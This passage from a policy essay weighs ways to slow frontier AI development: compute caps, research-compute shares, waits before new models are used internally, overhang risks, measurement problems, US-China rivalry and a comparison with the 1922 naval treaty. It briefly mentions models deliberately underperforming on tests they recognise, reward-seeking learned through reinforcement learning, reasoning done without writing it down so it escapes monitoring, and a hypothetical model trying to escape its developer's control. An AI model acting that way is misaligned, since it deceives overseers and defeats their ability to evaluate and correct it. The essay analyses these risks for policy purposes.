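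Infobae reports two further limits that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is some evidence against the second concern. It found that the best score by any developer had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. Most of METR's comparison period was therefore already fast by earlier standards, at least for the industry as a whole.

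The earlier acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) compared several growth curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A regulator who set a ten-year compute schedule in 2023 could not have allowed for this new kind of training.

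### Which design slows progress most?

A cap on training size looks weakest on this evidence. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, and Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 is ten times as high. A lower ceiling would affect more models, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to use their remaining compute to find efficient methods.

Limits on research compute would restrict those experiments directly. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimums for serving customers and published safety research, a company would have the equivalent of 10% of its compute for capabilities research, compared with 64% at Dean and Larsen's illustrative company. With that cut, the pace of progress would fall to 16% of its former level if it were proportional to compute, or to 40% if it rose with the square root of compute.

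The AI Futures Project assumes that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. This would take 3.8 years at 40% of full speed and 9.6 years at 16%. Both of these slower figures are for research compute that stays at the lower level. Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's compute would not ensure this, because the amount would grow as the company added chips.

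The AI Futures Project expects compute minimums to slow progress mainly while models are weak, and a nine-month wait to slow it more once they are strong. An example shows why. Suppose a company must complete three stages of research, each of which would take people 12 months without AI and ends with a new model. The company's current model makes research 1.2 times as fast, the model from the first stage makes it 3 times as fast, and the model from the second makes it 12 times as fast. Suppose the compute rule cuts the pace of research to 40% of what it would otherwise be, and the current model is already more than nine months old.

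| Months needed | No limit | Research compute cut | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 37.5 | 23.4 |

The compute cut makes every stage 2.5 times as long, so most of the time it adds is in the first stage, which was already slow. The wait for access to new models adds nothing to that stage, because the company has no newer model to hold back. In the last stage, the wait adds three months, twice as much as the compute cut, because researchers have to use a model that is a quarter as helpful as their latest.

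If the danger is concentrated in the last stage, as the AI Futures Project believes, the wait provides more of the time that matters, even though it delays the final model less overall. The project recommends choosing between compute minimums and the wait, but would allow a minimum for safety research alongside the wait.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. In the same example, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about 19 days in total, and the 90-day wait Amodei proposes would add about four months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A nine-month rule would have kept all three out of research until at least April 2027, while a 14-day rule would have held each back for two weeks.

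METR's estimate gives a rough upper bound on what such waits could achieve today. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI's extra contribution entirely would bring Anthropic back to about 1.2 times the old pace. That would be a large reduction, but models would still improve faster than they did in 2025.

### What builds up under a limit

A limit can leave developers with unused potential, called an overhang, which they can exploit suddenly when the limit ends. The size of the overhang depends on what the rule restricts. Suppose a rule lasts three years, efficiency rises sixfold a year, and the stock of chips grows fourfold a year unless the rule freezes it.

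| Rule for three years | Largest model at the end, in effective compute | Immediate jump if the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13,824 times today's | None |
| Freeze on the stock of chips | 216 times | None |
| Freeze on training size | 216 times | 64-fold |
| Training size cut to a third each year | 8 times | 1,728-fold |

If the rule freezes the size of training runs but lets companies keep buying chips, the effective compute of the largest runs grows no faster than under a freeze on chips. But when the rule ends, developers can use 64 times as much physical compute in their next run and return to where they would have been without a limit. The strictest rule in the table slows models most while it lasts and produces by far the largest jump afterwards.

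The researcher Tom Davidson has warned that letting compute grow during a slowdown builds up "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, which is why its Plan A provides for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses. The project considers such measures less important for limits within one country, which it expects to be short-lived anyway.

Freezing the stock of chips avoids this particular jump, since factories need time to produce more. But ideas can still accumulate, because researchers who lack the compute to test a method at full scale can write it down and try it when the limit ends. Companies can also prepare training data in the meantime. Ideas and data are harder to count than chips, and nobody can destroy an idea that several laboratories already know.

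One reply is that safety knowledge accumulates too. During three years of slower progress, researchers could learn to detect hidden aims in models, auditors could gain experience, and software maintainers could work through their backlog of flaws. Developers might then handle a sudden jump in capability better than they would have handled the same growth without a cap.

The strength of this argument depends on whether lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. With training size cut to a third each year, researchers would spend three years studying models with at most eight times today's effective compute, and might then face one with 1,728 times that maximum. Under a freeze on chips, they would encounter stronger models gradually and could correct mistakes as they went. The freeze looks safer on these figures, but it would leave less compute for customers.

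The timing of a limit matters for the same reason. The AI Futures Project notes that starting early mostly delays the point at which AI automates programming, and does less to lengthen the dangerous period afterward. Its researchers' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They agree on imposing aggressive limits once it arrives and trying moderate ones now to gain experience, but disagree about whether aggressive limits today would help.

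A regulator could spread out the jump by ending the limit in stages. If, after the freeze on their size ended, training runs could grow no faster than fourfold a year, the 64-fold jump would take three years. But this works only if the government or agreement enforcing it is still in place, and an overhang is most dangerous when an agreement collapses. A nine-month wait is safer in this respect, because even if it ended without warning, companies would gain at most nine months' worth of better models for their research.

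### Choosing what to measure

FLOP are the easiest unit to verify, but they measure the computation that goes into a model rather than what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The pace would then depend on progress in safety, with no fixed dates.

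Loss accounts for better pretraining methods, which FLOP do not. But it can rank finished models in the wrong order, as Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models show. The Chinese report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

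A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the score once a limit depended on it. For example, a company might exclude training data that resembled the test text so that its model appeared weaker.

A limit on loss could also make models less safe by pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward instead of doing what people want. Larger pretrained models did somewhat better on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan cautions that these results are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested. He also accepts that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it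 down, which makes them harder to monitor.

Capability indices measure finished models, including what they learn from reinforcement learning. A threshold only requires an index to rank models correctly, but a limit of, say, five points a year also requires each point to represent the same amount of progress. Degrees Celsius have this property, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI does. Five points might be a small advance at one level of capability and a dangerous one at another. METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed has the same weakness, because it depends on a point gained in 2026 being equal to one gained in 2024.

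Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is wider than five points, so a regulator could not be sure whether the next model had broken a five-point limit. Measurement may be hardest at the frontier, where a regulator needs it most. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, so METR could not set a good upper bound on the model's ability.

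A model with aims of its own might deliberately do badly on these tests, even if its developer had not trained it to. METR's researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises a capability test could underperform on purpose, though this finding doesn't show that models do so. Testing only public models would miss still more. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The general acceleration is visible only with the internal models included.

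Limits on research compute avoid these problems with test scores but require auditors to classify research. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. That decision matters for much of the company's work, since Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development and leads 26% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

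Anthropic also calculated that safety work received 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026. If research uses about 70% of the company's compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, that is about 4% of the total. To reach the AI Futures Project's minimum of 25%, the company would need to devote about six times as much compute to safety work. If auditors accepted the company's own labels, it could instead reach 25% by relabeling about a third of its capabilities research as safety research.

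## Would a rate limit calm the race between rivals?

A country or company that obeys a limit while its rivals ignore it falls behind, so each needs some assurance about the others. Suppose two countries each gain 6 units a month when both keep a limit and 2 when both race, while a country that races alone gains 10. If its rival takes three months to notice and then races too, the cheat gains an extra 12 units over those three months. After that, it gets 4 units a month less than under the limit. Over ten years these losses total 468 units, so both countries do better to comply.

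Cheating would pay if a country could win the race outright. If three months of breaking the limit alone gave it a lasting lead, its rival could no longer punish it. Rivals can therefore keep a limit only if they would discover a violation before it became decisive. They also have to agree on the limit, which is hard because any rule for growth favours somebody.

### Who gains from a growth rule?

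Suppose one country has 10 units of compute and another has 5.

| Rule | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 | 5 |
| Both may grow fourfold | 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 | 20 |
| Both may add 10 units | 20 | 15 | 1.33 to 1 | 5 |

The fourfold rule widens the gap between the countries without changing the ratio. Equal additions leave the gap unchanged and bring the ratio closer to one. The fourfold rule also allows more compute overall. If equal additions reached the same total of 60, the countries would end with 32.5 and 27.5.

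If each doubling of compute improves a model by the same amount, the ratio between the two countries' compute determines how far ahead the leader is. The absolute gap matters more for running AI workers or robots, because 20 extra units do four times as much work as five. Under the fourfold rule, the larger country would greatly widen its lead in using models, but not in building them.

In Plan A, the United States and China would have to agree on national shares of both robots and compute. China leads in industrial robots and the United States in AI chips, so each would keep its lead if national stocks grew proportionally. Equal shares per person would give China about four times as much of both as the United States. If the United States had the 80 million robots the scenario allows it in 2032, China would have about 330 million. American negotiators would probably want equal national totals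 for robots and proportional growth for chips, and Chinese negotiators would probably want the reverse.

A rule based on existing holdings also encourages both sides to build before the count, unless it uses a past date.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Navies had a similar dispute after the First World War. In February 1922, five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers.

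| Country | Cap (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Countries could not trade these allowances, and the treaty banned them from selling or giving warships to other navies. They also agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped dozens of ships, including some still under construction. Japan had hurried to commission the battleship *Mutsu* just before the conference and refused to scrap it. To restore the balance, the treaty allowed the United States to finish two more battleships and Britain to build two.

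Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting that figure, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

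The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no cap on the number of cruisers. Navies responded by building many cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan set one and extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. A limit on AI chips could similarly shift competition to better training methods, which are much harder to count than cruisers.

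Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as a permanent mark of inferiority. In November 1930, a month after Japan ratified the new limits, an ultranationalist shot the prime minister whose government had accepted them. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

The Washington Naval Treaty held back battleship construction for almost 15 years, even though it provided no inspectors and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded its 10,000-ton limit. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide, so no country could gain a decisive lead in secret. An AI developer that found a much better training method could gain such a lead in secret without building anything.

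### The debate in 2026

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards slower AI development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which does not slow development by itself but would help rivals check later promises.

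Other technology leaders supported the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down but meant different things by pacing. Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but should not stop, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). He thought companies should do what they could themselves, and that they needed government help most with international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research. Under Musk's version, developers could still use unreleased models to build stronger ones, so the race would continue out of public view. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Demis Hassabis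 of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support.

President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race to China if it regulated hastily. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told companies to slow down if their models frightened them and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they had a selfish reason to be cautious, because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

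Sacks is right that a company can act alone, and two have done so. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, which is why Amodei asked for government support.

China's government also criticized the essay. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with a demand to keep advanced chips from China. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to widen the American lead over three to five years to make room for later negotiations. These would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might eventually include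 a shared speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Chinese officials could see this as an offer to negotiate once China was weaker.

Governments did agree on smaller measures that month. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on safety. It calls for internal controls and outside evaluation but is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord does not limit pace, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could at least help them learn what their rivals are doing.

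### Delays that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without an agreement. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company with Meta, which was speeding up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes a further pause in September, which set the company back against its rivals and which it made without knowing what standards they were following.

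On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by January, and that it had already used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

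Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see training begin. It also points out that Anthropic's October share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed slower progress as a risk to investors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, the blogger accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

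Embedded evaluators could check the dates. METR's researchers have worked inside Anthropic, but thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Even if evaluators had full access, a company that wanted credit for a six-week delay could write down a planned date six weeks earlier than it could manage. A monthly limit on a company's research compute is easier to verify than a promise to go slower than planned, because an auditor does not need to know what the company would otherwise have done.

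### Would China slow down too?

Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will pull ahead. If the United States had a seven-month lead and went at half speed while China kept its present pace, China would catch up in 14 months.

Chinese developers are moving as fast as they are partly because of American work. They train on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have used it, and copy methods that have already succeeded. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The larger figure relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13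 months. The institute thinks distillation lets Chinese developers make up half of that lead.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens it by 3.25 months. The table applies this rule to two cases, one in which following always recovers half of the lead and one in which it recovers up to 6.5 months.

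| American compute | Advantage | Lead with no following | Following recovers half | Following recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halved | 8-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Cut to a quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Cut from 64 units to 10 | 2.5-fold | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's proposed compute shares for research. Copying lets a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, so on these assumptions the United States never falls behind. But it could lose its whole lead, and would then find it much harder to keep slowing down.

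The 16-fold figure is uncertain. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, estimates that China will spend $220 billion on AI in 2026, about a quarter of the American total. Comparing only large technology companies' capital spending gives one-eighth (The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026)). If a fourfold difference in spending meant a fourfold difference in compute, the lead without following would be only 6.5 months. But advanced chips cost far more in China, so each dollar buys less computing, and the leading developers have only part of the national total.

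The value of a compute advantage is uncertain too. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months, though this estimate starts from a larger lead. All these figures also assume that the past relationship between compute and capability will hold as AI takes over more research.

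Delays in release work differently, because they don't slow American research and they deprive followers of models to copy. Suppose American developers now keep a new model to themselves for two months, and Chinese developers match it seven months after its release. The true gap is then nine months. If American developers held each model for six months longer, the gap would grow to 15 months, unless Chinese developers could stay closer on their own, say within 14 months.

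In this example, the gap between public models would shrink from seven months to six, because American companies would release models that were already eight months old. The United States would be further ahead, but anyone who compared public models would think China was catching up.

The argument applies only to the help that rivals get from a release. Spies, departing employees and rumours can spread a method before the public sees the model. Delays will also achieve less if companies succeed in blocking distillation. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its safeguards, which include hiding its models' reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But customers can still see the code that a model writes and most of the actions it takes, and Chinese developers seem to have copied most in programming.

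A larger lead might not make the United States more willing to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that they judge the race partly by China's strengths in other areas, many of which matter little to frontier AI. If so, no measured lead in AI would be enough for them. The country that is behind usually has more reason to want a limit, so a wider gap may make China more interested in a deal and the United States less interested.

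### Is a limit a cartel?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slower development would protect established companies. They could cut spending on research without fearing that a rival would overtake them, while newcomers struggled with the cost of regulation. The article compares Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law with a plan that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression. Swope's plan helped inspire government-approved industry cartels. The article also compares outside evaluation to the published rates that helped railway cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts.

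Rival developers have a financial incentive to accept a rate limit. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $200 billion, and each one's share equals its share of their total research spending. By the formula used earlier for the halibut fleet, each will spend $50 billion. If a limit halves both budgets, they will still split the market equally, but each will be $25 billion better off. Halibut boat owners made a similar gain when individual quotas ended their race, and customers still got their fish. With AI, customers would have to wait longer for better models, so the companies would gain partly by making customers worse off. The limit is worthwhile only if the extra safety is worth more than the delay.

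Rules also cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. The article reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. At $200 million a year, this would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion and 20% for one that earned $1 billion. Exempting small developers would help most of them, but a company close to the frontier would face the full cost before it earned as much as the leaders.

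Tradable permits add another kind of market power. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), the economist Robert Hahn studied a permit market with one large firm and many small ones. He found that the market minimises total cost only if the large firm first receives exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it receives more, it sells too few to keep the price up, and if it receives fewer, it buys too few to keep the price down.

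The earlier example of two firms with 80 permits shows the size of the effect. Firm A is now the large firm, and a group of small firms with the same total demand as B takes B's place. In a competitive market, A would get 60 permits and the price would be $40.

| A's first allocation | A's final holding | Permit price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53.3 | $33.3 |
| 60 | 60 | $40 |
| 80 | 66.7 | $46.7 |

When A starts with 40 permits, the firms still gain $356 of the possible $400 from trade. Market power therefore wastes 11% of the possible gain here, while a ban on trade would waste all of it. The loss could be much greater if A also bought permits to raise its rivals' costs, a motive that Misiolek and Elder analysed in 1989.

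Most current AI proposals involve no tradable permits, so Hahn's result does not apply to them. A rate limit can also be designed to reduce incumbents' other advantages. A minimum share of compute for customers increases the supply of AI services, whereas a cartel usually restricts supply. Limits on the largest developers' research would help smaller ones catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that any intervention avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. However, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

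A company's self-interest is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, even though it does not prove the company's warning false. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry regulating itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning.

### Who can change the schedule?

Rivals will plan around a schedule only if they trust whoever can change it. The naval treaty set a fixed ratio, scheduled a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and required countries to give two years' notice before leaving. These terms made it predictable, but Japan could not raise its share without the other countries' consent, so it eventually left. A rigid AI schedule could fail the same way if one country's chip industry grew much faster than its share. It would also keep releasing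 compute on the planned dates even after evidence of a new danger emerged.

Discretion over releases causes a different problem. Suppose two countries agree to release 10 more units every July, and one then reports that a new model has tried to escape its developer's control. If the release goes ahead unless both countries agree to stop it, the country that wants to go faster will win the dispute. If the release requires both countries' approval, the more cautious country will win, and a country that had fallen behind could block its rival's growth by claiming to be worried.

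*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises a related objection. In the plan's scenario, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents settle the dispute by bargaining and threats. The critic doubts that either country would let its rival destroy its data centres without first agreeing on a procedure for such disputes. Countries can detect a missile launch by radar, but they would have to judge a dangerous advance in AI from the opinions of experts who often disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that shared information about research would still improve on the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure.

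Better information can't solve every dispute, because inspectors can show that both sides are keeping a bargain without making its terms acceptable. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an international body.

U.S. proposals differ on who should decide and how much evidence should be required. Amodei's November essay would let a government agency set thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated earlier would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A court is harder for companies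 or politicians to pressure, but by the time a risk is imminent, slowing the next training run may no longer help. OpenAI has not given numbers for the flexible limits it proposed.

Officials could publish the release schedule along with the rule for changing it. For example, they could halve the next release if two of three independent evaluators found that a model had evaded monitoring, and restore the full amount once developers had fixed the fault. Companies and foreign governments could then predict most changes, although they would have an incentive to influence the evaluators.

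Any agreement also needs a notice period that suits the technology. Two years' notice gave other navies time to respond because a battleship took longer than that to build. Frontier compute has been doubling every six months, so a country that could expand freely during a two-year notice period might have 16 times as much compute by the end. An AI agreement would have to keep its limits and inspectors in place until the notice period was over.
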